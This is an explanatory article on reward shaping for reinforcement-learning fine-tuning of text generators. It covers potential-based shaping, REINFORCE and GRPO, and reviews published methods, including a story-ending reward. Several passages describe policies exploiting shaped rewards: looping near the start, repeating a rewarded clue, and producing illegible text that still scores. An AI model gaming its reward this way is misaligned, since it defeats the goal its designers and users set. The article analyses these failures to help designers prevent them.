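# Reward shaping for fine-tuning text generators: rewarding progress toward a goal and keeping the output natural

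## Text generation as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reward shaping gives a learning system extra rewards partway through a task, so that it gets feedback before the task is over. It is a technique in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program tries something, a scoring rule rates the result with a number, and an update makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models, which means adjusting models that have already learned to write from a large body of text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, date the large-scale use of reinforcement learning for fine-tuning to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model.

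Such training often has a goal that is easier to check than to demonstrate, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, code that passes its tests, or a story that reaches a chosen ending. An *outcome reward* is a single reward, given at the end of the text, for reaching the goal. Outcome rewards are simple to specify, but models learn slowly from them, so designers add *shaped rewards* at intermediate points. They must then decide what to reward along the way and how to keep the text natural while training pushes it toward the goal. A score for reaching an ending doesn't measure the quality of the prose, so a model can earn it with repetitive, odd or even illegible text.

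### One token at a time

A *generator*, as used here, is a language model that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 32,000 to 128,000 tokens according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generation stops at a special end marker or at a length limit.

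The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the prompt "The ship sailed" can be followed only by "safely" or "blindly", and then only by "home" or "on", there are four possible texts. If both words are equally likely at each step, each text has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, a series of states in which a learner takes actions and collects rewards. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete text. The generator itself is the *policy*, the rule that gives each action its probability in each state, because its softmax supplies those probabilities.

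Text is an easier setting than most in one respect: appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, whereas a robot that turns its wheels may slip. Yang and colleagues note that all the randomness comes from the policy. A trainer can also return to any intermediate state by feeding the partial text back to the model, which makes it possible to try many continuations from the same point.

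The designer chooses how much text counts as one action. *TDRM* (2025), a work on reward models for reasoning, treats each newly generated sentence as an action. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, treat the entire output as a single action. This choice affects shaping because a text that counts as one action has no intermediate points at which to place a reward.

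### Reward, return and advantage

A *reward* is a number attached to a step, and the *return* is the sum of all the rewards a text receives. The return from a given step counts only the rewards from that step onward. If the only reward is an outcome reward, every step before the last has a reward of zero, so the return from any step is the same final number. Many applications of reinforcement learning also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. This factor is nearly always 1 in language-model training, which means no discount. A smaller factor would reduce the final reward more for long texts than for short ones, and so favour short texts.

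The *value* of a partial text is the average return the current policy would receive from that point on. For outcome rewards, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes it as the expected final reward. The *advantage* of a token is the average return after taking that token minus the value of the text before it.

Suppose the goal in the ship example is the ending "safely home", which has a reward of 1, while the other three texts have a reward of 0. The prompt alone then has a value of 0.25. The value rises to 0.5 after "safely" and falls to 0 after "blindly", so "safely" has an advantage of +0.25 and "blindly" has an advantage of −0.25.

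### The REINFORCE update

Most methods for training generators this way descend from REINFORCE, which *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented for small neural networks. The aim is to raise the generator's average reward, which is the sum of each possible text's probability times its reward. Changing the model's parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient of the average is the sum of each reward times the gradient of its text's probability.

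Nobody can add up that sum, because there are far too many possible texts. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. With this substitution the sum becomes an average over texts drawn from the generator, and a modest number of samples can estimate it. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token. For one sampled text *y* after a prompt *x*, the update is

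$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the step size, *R* for the return and π for the policy. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the parameters must move to make the sampled token more likely, so a high return raises the probability of every token in the text. The *baseline* *b* is a reference level for the return, often an average of earlier or parallel results. Subtracting it reduces the noise from sample to sample. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give a short proof that this leaves the average update unchanged as long as *b* does not depend on the sampled text.

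In the ship example, there are only two words to choose from, so the softmax depends on a single number, the score of "safely" minus the score of "blindly". By Williams's formula for a two-way choice, the slope is 1 minus the probability of "safely" if "safely" was chosen, and the negative of that probability if it was not. At even odds, the slope is +0.5 or −0.5. The table lists the change in the score of "safely" after each possible text, using a step size of 1 and three ways of weighting the slope.

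| Sampled text | Reward | Weight: reward | Weight: reward minus 0.25 | Weight: the first word's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safely home | 1 | +0.5 | +0.375 | +0.125 |
| safely on | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| blindly home | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| blindly on | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Average | 0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

All three columns have the same average, but they differ in how closely the update from a single sample matches it. With the plain reward, three texts in four change nothing. When "safely home" comes up, the score of "safely" rises by 0.5 and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62. With the baseline, every text has some effect, but "safely on" makes "safely" less likely, even though "safely" was the right first word and the mistake was "on". This happens because REINFORCE applies the same multiplier to every token in a text, whether the token was right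 or wrong. Williams found the version with one reward at the end "especially slow" and gave this as the reason. If the advantage of each word were known exactly, every sample would change the scores in the right direction by the right amount. In practice the advantage has to be estimated, and much of the work on progress rewards is an attempt to find a usable estimate.

Two descendants of REINFORCE recur throughout the literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which reuses each batch of samples for several updates and removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, say 20 percent, from its old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a score of 0 meant random behaviour and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without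 it.

PPO usually trains a second model to estimate values, often about as large as the generator. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't need this second model. It samples a group of texts for the same prompt, then calculates each text's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the text's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With outcome rewards, every token in a text has the same advantage.

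### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Suppose a text must pass ten points in order to reach its goal, and has a 0.5 chance of passing each one after passing the previous one. Its chance of reaching the goal is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. Under plain REINFORCE, an average of 1,023 out of every 1,024 texts earn zero reward and provide no training signal, including those that failed only at the tenth point. Each additional point halves the chance of success, so the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the task.

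Comparing samples within a group does not solve this. If all the texts in a group fail, each one's reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. With groups of eight, fewer than 1 percent of groups in the ten-point example would contain even one success. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that even at a success rate of 10 percent, 43 percent of groups of eight provide no training signal. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 83 percent of samples received a reward of zero during training on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

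Razin and colleagues proved more generally that the expected update for a prompt shrinks toward zero as the spread of rewards among the generator's outputs shrinks, even if the average reward is far below the best possible. A graded score therefore does not help by itself if all the outputs score about equally badly. In experiments with two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base, three of seven text-generation datasets contained a considerable number of such prompts. Raising the learning rate or adding randomness did not solve the problem. A short phase of ordinary training on example answers worked better, and on some datasets, examples for 1 percent of the prompts were enough to reach 96 percent of the reward achieved with a full set. Where good examples exist, training on a small number of them is therefore an alternative to reward shaping.

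When a *sparse* reward, which arrives rarely, gives too little signal, the remedy is to replace it with a *dense* one, which arrives often. Suppose a text must pass ten points in turn, with an even chance at each. If every point passed earns a small reward, half of all texts earn something, and a group of eight gives no signal only if all eight stop at the same point, which happens in about 0.4 percent of groups. Dense rewards also assign credit to each token more precisely. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO in which a *process reward model*, a trained model that scores each step of a solution, supplies the intermediate rewards. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards at the end of its own step and of later ones. A bad finish still lowers the advantage of a good opening, but the opening's own reward can offset part of that.

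Reward shaping requires someone to decide what counts as reaching an intermediate point, and Yang and colleagues warn that every added reward is one more thing the policy can exploit. They say sparse rewards leave room for solutions that no designer foresaw, such as "Move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. A shaped reward can even change which text scores best, although potential-based shaping avoids this under certain conditions.

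### Perplexity and KL divergence

Keeping text natural requires measuring how far it has moved from normal output. The usual baseline is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. Two measures of distance from this baseline are common.

*Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is under a given language model, on average per token. It equals 1 divided by the *n*th root of the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's *n* tokens. For example, four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 have a product of 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been picked from four equally likely options. Replacing the last token with a bizarre one of probability 1/2,048 raises the perplexity to 16.

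While perplexity rates a text, *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions, such as the next-token probabilities of the trained policy and of the reference model. It is the average of ln(p/q) over all tokens, weighted by p, where p and q are a token's probabilities under the first and second distributions. If the reference model gives "home" and "on" 0.5 each, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical distributions give zero. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the order has to be stated.

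The divergence adds up token by token, so small shifts at each step can amount to a large one over a long text. Training code estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy samples, because there are too many possible texts to list. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts 0.04 times such an estimate from its training objective. This is one form of the *KL penalty*, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

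## When a shaped reward leaves the goal unchanged

A well-known failure of reward shaping involved a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

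Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a numerical example. Every step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 points overall and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back again then earns 1 point, so an agent that repeats this forever collects more than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting a further 3 points for each step back fixes this, because the round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

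### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. A shaped reward *F* gives a number to each step from a state *s* to the next state *s′*, and the learner trains on the original reward plus *F*. A *potential* Φ gives a number to each state, saying how promising it is. The shaped reward is *potential-based* if

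$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem covers every potential, good or bad: a policy is optimal under the original reward plus *F* exactly when it is optimal under the original reward alone.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the task's transitions or its original reward, potential-based shaping is the only change sure to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Any other bonus changes the best policy in some task.

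A loop can still earn a nonzero bonus under the theorem. If γ is 0.99 and every state has a potential of −10, each step earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = +0.1, whether or not it is part of a loop. But the discounted sum of these bonuses over an endless run is 10 whatever the learner does, so looping brings no advantage.

### Why the bonuses cancel in a finite text

For text, the proof takes one line. Let γ be 1, as is usual for language models, and let every finished text have a potential of zero. Call the prompt *s*₀, the partial texts after each token *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and the finished text *s*<sub>T</sub>. The shaped rewards then add up to

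$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears twice, with a plus sign when the text reaches that state and a minus sign when it leaves, so it cancels. Only the potential of the prompt remains, and the generator does not choose the prompt. Every text written for a given prompt therefore loses the same amount, and so does every policy's average return. The best policy stays the best, and the difference in average return between any two policies does not change.

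The ship example from the previous section, where only "safely home" earns an outcome reward, illustrates the cancelling. Using each partial text's value as its potential gives 0.25 for the prompt, 0.5 after "safely" and 0 after "blindly".

| Text | Outcome reward | Reward at first word, with shaping | Reward at second word, with shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safely home | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
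| safely on | 0 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| blindly home | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| blindly on | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Each total is the outcome reward minus 0.25.

The shaping rewards cancel only if the number added on reaching a partial text is the same number subtracted on leaving it. This helps settle an apparent disagreement about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee survives such changes. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on predicted text length and recommends keeping it fixed, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if it changes. If a trainer updates the potential between batches but scores all of each text with one version, the shaping rewards still add up to a sum that depends only on the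 prompt.

### If finished texts keep their potential

Without the condition on finished texts, the sum is Φ(*s*<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(*s*₀), and the first term depends on what the generator wrote. The policy then trains on the outcome reward plus the potential of the finished text. Suppose the potential is a judge model's rating of how exciting a text sounds, with 1.2 for "blindly on" and 0.1 for "safely home". Their returns, before subtracting the prompt's potential, are 1.2 and 1.1, so the best policy now writes "blindly on".

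This problem does not appear in the original theorem, because its undiscounted version has a single end state. Klassen's bicycle goal has a potential of 9, which does no harm because every completed ride ends there. Texts can end in many different states, so the designer has to set the potential of every end state to zero, or at least to the same number, including those where a text stops at the length limit.

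Unlike a bicycle ride, a text also never returns to an earlier state. It only grows, so each partial text has exactly one history. With γ equal to 1, a designer can therefore write any bonus for individual steps as a change in potential by defining the potential as the total bonus so far. Writing the bonus this way doesn't protect the original goal unless the designer also subtracts the whole potential at the end of the text.

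For example, a mystery writer might earn 1 point for each mention of a clue. The table compares this rule with two others for three possible stories. The outcome rewards are invented. In the last column, the potential is the number of mentions so far, and it drops to zero once the story is finished.

| Story | Outcome reward | With 1 point per mention | With 1 point for the first mention only | With changes in potential |
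|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clue, strong ending | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One mention, weaker ending | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ten mentions, no ending | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding each mention gives the story with ten mentions the highest score. The potential-based rule also adds a point for each mention, but it subtracts all ten points at the end of the story, so repetition doesn't increase the total reward. This holds even though the number of mentions is a poor measure of progress.

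Rewarding only the first mention stops the repetition but still ranks the story with the weaker ending above the one with the strong ending. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that a one-time milestone bonus avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which course of action scores best. In general, if two finished texts for the same prompt keep different bonuses, that difference can outweigh any smaller difference in their outcome rewards. The reward for nearness to a chosen story ending, described in the next section, is not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged.

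Researchers have looked for ways to keep other bonuses from changing the optimal policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method converted arbitrary rewards into a potential-based form, but a 2022 analysis showed that this conversion can still change the optimal policy. The 2022 work proposed shrinking the bonus during training instead, so that only the original reward remains at the end.

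### In REINFORCE, shaping acts as a baseline

The same cancelling works from any point in the text. Starting at *s*<sub>t</sub>, the remaining shaped rewards add up to −Φ(*s*<sub>t</sub>), so the shaped return from there onward is

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

where *G*<sub>t</sub> is the original return from that step onward. A common version of REINFORCE multiplies each token's gradient by this return. The potential depends on the text before the token but not on the token itself, which makes it a baseline. It has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1 and their slopes therefore add up to 0.

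Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derived this result for text generation in *Beyond Imitation*. They trained a model on example answers and used the log-probability it gives each token as a reward. In their theory, this reward equals an underlying task reward plus a change in value, so both rewards give the same REINFORCE gradient, up to a baseline. Invariance also preserves a reward's flaws. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so adding them up favours short texts. Li and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the log-probabilities given by a checkpoint saved halfway through the same training.

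Shaping can change how noisy the updates are. Suppose the ship text has already reached "safely", with "home" and "on" equally likely. With a step size of 1 and no shaping, the score of "home" relative to "on" rises by 0.5 if the sampled word is "home" and does not change if it is "on". With a potential of 0.5 after "safely", it rises by 0.25 in both cases. The average is 0.25 either way, but with shaping every sample gives exactly that change. If the potential were −10 instead, the changes would be +5.5 and −5, which still average 0.25 but vary so much that they would hide that average in any small batch. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that the theorem covers the set of optimal policies, not the speed of learning, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

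Shaping therefore has less effect than you might expect from its step-by-step rewards. In the first table, "safely" earns +0.25 as soon as it appears. If "on" follows, the return from the first word onward is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so REINFORCE still makes "safely" less likely, just as it did with a plain baseline of 0.25.

In basic GRPO, where all tokens in a text share one advantage, potential-based shaping does not change the advantages, so it has no effect on noise either. It lowers each text's total reward and the group average by the same amount, Φ(*s*₀), and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) derives the more general result that an added score affects the group's advantages only through its deviation from the group's mean. A group in which every text fails therefore still gives no training signal when potential-based shaping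 is added.

The step-by-step variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* raises a different problem. It normalises each step's reward by subtracting the mean of all step rewards in the group, so it subtracts that mean ten times from the total for a ten-step text but only five times for a five-step text. Potential-based rewards then no longer add up to the same number for every text, and the number of steps can influence which text scores best.

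### Where shaping still helps

Shaping can help more when a second model, a *critic*, learns to estimate values. Many critics learn by temporal differences, adjusting their estimate at one step toward the next reward plus their own estimate at the next step. With only an outcome reward, every reward before the last token is zero, and information about the result spreads backward gradually over many updates. A good potential supplies an early estimate at every step.

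The best potential would be the value itself. With that potential, the average shaped return in the ship example is zero from the prompt and from either first word, so a critic that starts at zero is already correct. In practice, designers use rough estimates. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, as Klassen presents it, a program collects four flags in order and then reaches a goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated journey. A designer could build a potential the same way for a story with planned plot points.

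Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), showed that this head start is no more than a choice of initial values. A learner that keeps a table of values and receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts its table at the potential and receives no shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping* cautions against extending the exact equivalence to neural networks, because their initial estimates can't be set one state at a time. With a neural network, the gain from shaping comes before the critic is accurate. Once the critic has learned the shaped values perfectly, its estimates are lower by exactly the potential, so the advantages are the same as without shaping.

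The choice of potential also affects what the writer learns when the horizon is short, because shaping is then no longer guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. Suppose a trainer credits each word only with the reward at that word. In the ship example, the potential equals the value, so "safely" has a weight of +0.25, its true advantage, whether "home" or "on" follows. With the clue-counting potential, the same training would teach the writer to repeat the clue, since the deduction at the end lies beyond the horizon.

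Discounting can also make nearby shaped rewards dominate what a learned critic learns early in training, because at a factor of 0.99 per token, a reward 500 tokens away shrinks to less than 1 percent of its size. The potential is still only a baseline for REINFORCE if the shaping formula contains the same discount factor as the return. If the designer leaves the factor out, early gains in potential count for more than the later drops that would otherwise cancel them, and the goal can change. *Length Value Model* lists a matching discount factor among its conditions for this reason.

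### An early use in machine translation

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, 2016) applied potential-based shaping to translation, under one of the conditions where it can help. Their generator produced a translation word by word, and a critic used temporal-difference learning to predict the score still to come after each possible next word. The outcome reward was a version of BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

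The potential of an incomplete sentence was the BLEU score of the words so far, and the potential of a complete sentence was zero, as the proof requires. The reward for the last word was therefore the full score minus the potential of the sentence without that word. This made the reward for every word equal to the gain in score from adding it, and the rewards added up to the score of the whole translation.

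An example from the work illustrates the formula for the shaped return. For a short German sentence, the critic's highest estimate fell from 6.6 at the first word to 0.2 by the end. Each estimate covers only the gains still to come, so it falls as the translation's score accumulates.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested the parts of their method by training versions with one part missing on about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs. The best BLEU score on validation data within ten passes through the training data was 23.16 with shaping and 22.61 without. Removing temporal-difference learning lowered the best score to 16.36. The comparison gives only one figure per version, and some scores were still rising when it ended, so the half-point gain is weak evidence of faster learning and shows little about the final result. Shaping also slightly improved REINFORCE in a separate task, correcting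 misspelled text. The theory predicts small gains like these for a change that affects only noise and learning speed.

### Shapley values and other recent claims

Researchers often claim the same guarantee for newer language-model methods, and these claims can be checked against the conditions above. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, and divide it among the parts of a text, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. They use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each part's share is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time, with missing parts left blank. Exact calculation takes exponentially many scores, so Cao and colleagues approximate it by considering the parts in groups.

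The shares add up to the score of the whole text, so when γ is 1, replacing the final reward with them leaves every text's total reward unchanged. The same policy therefore maximises the average total. Cao and colleagues prove this, and the result holds as long as the shares add up exactly.

Cao and colleagues also describe their method as potential-based shaping, but they never specify a potential in their proof. In general none exists, because a potential must depend only on the text so far, whereas the credit for an early word depends on later words. This matters because they train with PPO, which normally evaluates a token by the rewards from that token onward.

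Suppose a reward model for positive film reviews gives "not" −0.2, "bad" −1, "good" +1, "not bad" +0.6 and "not good" −0.6. "Bad" changes the score by −1 when it comes first and by +0.8 when it joins "not", so its share is the average, −0.1. For "good" the changes are +1 and −0.4, so its share is +0.3. A generator that has already written "not" therefore gets more reward from that point on by adding "good", although "not bad" is the better text. "Not" gets +0.7 in "not bad" and −0.9 in "not good", but the update for the second word leaves out this reward because it belongs to an earlier step. The shares in each text add up to its original score, which is enough to preserve the best policy in theory but not to make such training move toward it. Treating "not bad" as a single phrase would avoid the problem here, and Cao and colleagues use phrases for texts of medium length.

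Their experiments were still favourable. The table shows the average reward-model score on test prompts after training with the reward given all at the end, spread evenly over all tokens, or split into Shapley shares.

| Task | Reward at the end | Even spread | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

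A judge model preferred summaries from Shapley training to those from the end-only reward in 61.2 percent of comparisons, and preferred answers from Shapley training in 56.3 percent. Spreading the reward evenly also preserves every total, but it did worse than the end-only reward on helpful answers. The advantage of Shapley shares must therefore come from how they divide the credit.

The shaped reward in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* can change the optimal policy, although Chu (2026) concludes that it does not. Chu trains a small network to score complete responses and adds 0.3 times the score to the reward. Chu writes this score as a sum of changes in potential and argues that the optimal policy stays the same because the sum depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the response itself, which the policy generates, and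 Chu does not set its potential to zero. If the potential of every finished response were zero, the added score would be the same for all responses to a prompt, and GRPO, which Chu uses for the main experiments, would cancel it.

Chu reports that the added score raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions, from 84.3 percent with plain GRPO to 90.8 percent. Policy-invariant shaping could not have produced this gain under GRPO. The network works as a second reward model, and its score changes the goal of training.

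## Rewarding nearness to a chosen story ending

A reward for progress toward an ending needs an estimate of how near the ending is, because an unfinished story can't pass or fail a test. In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) based their estimate on existing stories. Characters in these stories tend to meet shortly before they fall in love, while departures tend to be further from that event. A plot in which two people have just met is therefore probably closer to a romance than one in which somebody has just left. They counted such distances, rewarded every step of a plot for its nearness to the chosen ending, and reached that ending in 94 percent of stories. Three years later, a team with two of the same members tried the reward on a model that writes whole sentences. This model reached the ending less often, and readers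 found its grammar worse than before.

### Plots without sentences

The 2018 generator wrote plots as chains of *events*. An event has four slots, for a subject, a verb, an object and one further noun, and some can be empty. A program filled the slots using sentences from existing stories. It replaced each noun with a more general category from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and each verb with its class in VerbNet, which groups related verbs. For example, a person later turned an event consisting of "relative", the class "disappearance" and two empty slots into the sentence "My cousin died." These replacements leave so few distinct verbs and nouns that the same patterns recur often enough to be counted.

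Tambwekar and colleagues counted a plot as reaching its goal if it ended with an event whose verb belonged to a chosen class. They tested two classes, "admire", which they used for falling in love, and "marry". Their full collection of film summaries was too varied, so they had an algorithm sort it into 100 groups by topic and kept one that looked like soap operas. They trained a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, on this group to read one event and write the next.

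A reward given only for reaching the goal would have been rare, since about 22 percent of the held-out stories ended in one of the two verb classes. Tambwekar and colleagues therefore scored every event by its verb and trained the network further with REINFORCE. The update multiplies each event's gradient by that event's own score, ignoring later events. There is also no separate reward for the outcome, so the invariance theorem has no original goal to apply to. Whether a story reaches the chosen ending depends entirely on how well the verb scores measure progress toward it.

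### The distance and frequency terms

The score has two parts. For a verb *v* and a goal verb *g*, the formulas are

$$r_1(v)=\log\sum_{s\in S_{v,g}}\bigl(l_s-d_s(v,g)\bigr)\qquad r_2(v)=\log\frac{k_{v,g}}{N_v}\qquad R(v)=\alpha\,r_1(v)\,r_2(v)$$

The distance term *r*₁ is a sum over every story *s* in which the verb *v* comes before the goal verb *g*. Each story contributes its length, *l*<sub>s</sub>, minus the number of events between the two verbs, *d*<sub>s</sub>, so small distances give a large sum. The frequency term *r*₂ is meant to lower the reward for verbs that seldom lead to the goal. It is *k*, the number of times *v* appears before the goal verb, divided by *N*, the number of times *v* appears at all. The final reward *R* is the product of *r*₁, *r*₂ and a normalisation constant α.

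The problem comes from the frequency term. It is the logarithm of a fraction that is never above 1, so it is never positive. The distance term is positive in any realistic corpus, so the product of the two is never positive either, and it is lower for verbs nearer the goal.

The table shows this calculation for three verbs, using invented counts and "admire" as the goal. Every story has ten events, and each verb appears once before the goal in each of 20 stories. The logarithms are natural, but another base would not change the order of the verbs.

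| Verb | Distance from goal | Total uses | Distance term | Frequency term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meet | 2 | 40 | 5.08 | −0.69 | −3.52 |
| leave | 8 | 40 | 3.69 | −0.69 | −2.56 |
| arrest | 2 | 200 | 5.08 | −2.30 | −11.69 |

"Meet" should rank first. It is closer to the goal than "leave" and leads there equally often, and it is as close as "arrest" but leads there more often. However, a positive α gives the order "leave", "meet", "arrest", because the distance term then favors verbs farther from the goal. A negative α reverses the order, leaving "meet" second, because the frequency term then favors verbs that lead to the goal less often.

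Tambwekar and colleagues write that they normalised the rewards across all the verbs in the corpus, but they do not give a value for α. One natural method is to divide each product by the sum of all the products. That sum is negative, so the rewards would be positive, with nearness rewarded and frequency penalised. Shifting the scores so that the lowest is zero would keep the order if the constant is positive. No shift or rescaling can move "meet" from the middle to the top, but a small change to the formula would. Using the fraction itself instead of its logarithm gives 2.54 for "meet", 1.84 for "leave" and 0.51 for "arrest". Adding the two logarithms instead of multiplying them produces the same order.

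The distance term also makes common verbs look near the goal, because it sums over stories instead of averaging. If "leave" came before the goal in 100 stories instead of 20, its sum would be 200, against 160 for "meet", even though "leave" would still be eight events away from the goal.

### Clusters of verbs

Even with a sound score, a generator rewarded more for verbs nearer the goal gets the most reward by writing the goal verb immediately, so the couple would marry in the second event. To prevent this, Tambwekar and colleagues sorted all verbs by score and divided them into clusters with Jenks natural breaks, a map-making method that groups numbers so that the values within each group are close together. The model could choose the next verb only from the cluster following the current verb's cluster. It could fill the event's other three slots without this restriction.

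With four clusters, for example, a plot that begins with somebody leaving might have to include a visit and a meeting before anyone falls in love. The clusters set the pace of the story by limiting what the model may sample during training, and the reward then makes the sampled verbs more likely.

Tambwekar and colleagues tested the result by starting a story from each event in the held-out data. Generation stopped when the goal verb appeared, when the model produced an end marker, or after 15 lines.

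| Goal | Model | Goal reached | Perplexity | Average length in events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| admire | Before reward training | 35.5% | 48.1 | 7.1 |
| admire | Reward, no clusters | 15.8% | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| admire | Reward and clusters | 94.3% | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| marry | Before reward training | 39.9% | 48.1 | 6.9 |
| marry | Reward, no clusters | 24.1% | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| marry | Reward and clusters | 93.4% | 7.1 | 5.8 |

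Averaged over the two goals, the model reached the chosen ending in 38 percent of stories before reward training. Training without verb clusters lowered this to 20 percent, and training with them raised it to 94 percent. Tambwekar and colleagues explain that without the restriction, the model seldom picks a verb from the next cluster, so the reward is usually low. That is plausible, but the results don't show how much the graded score contributes once the clusters are in place. Keeping the clusters and giving every permitted verb the same reward would have helped test this.

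The results suggest that the rewards were positive in practice, and that either the constant α was negative or the program used a different formula. In REINFORCE, a negative reward makes the sampled event less likely. With clusters, the model samples only verbs that lie one step further along the route to the goal, so negative rewards would have taught it to avoid that route, but it learned to follow it. The code is public as *StoryPlot RewardShaping* (2019), and comparing it with the printed equation would help anyone who plans to reuse the reward.

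### What the perplexity and the ratings measured

Perplexity, which measures how poorly the trained model predicts held-out human plots, fell from 48 to about 7. Tambwekar and colleagues attribute the drop to a reward based on the statistics of the same corpus. The reward can hardly be the whole explanation, because a model that ends 93 percent of its stories in marriage should, if anything, be worse at predicting a corpus in which a quarter end that way. The reward-trained models also had 200 more rounds of training than the baseline, which could account for some of the drop. Perplexity was calculated on chains of events, so it doesn't measure the quality of the prose.

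Readers can't easily judge events, so Tambwekar and colleagues trained 26 people to rewrite them as short sentences. They asked the writers to stay faithful to each event, even if a different verb would improve the story. The writers translated five stories from the reward-trained model, five from the baseline and three from the film summaries. Two people translated each story separately and then agreed on a final version. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 175 people each read one story of each kind and rated their agreement with nine statements. The researchers excluded 25 of these people from the analysis for failing a simple check or skipping questions.

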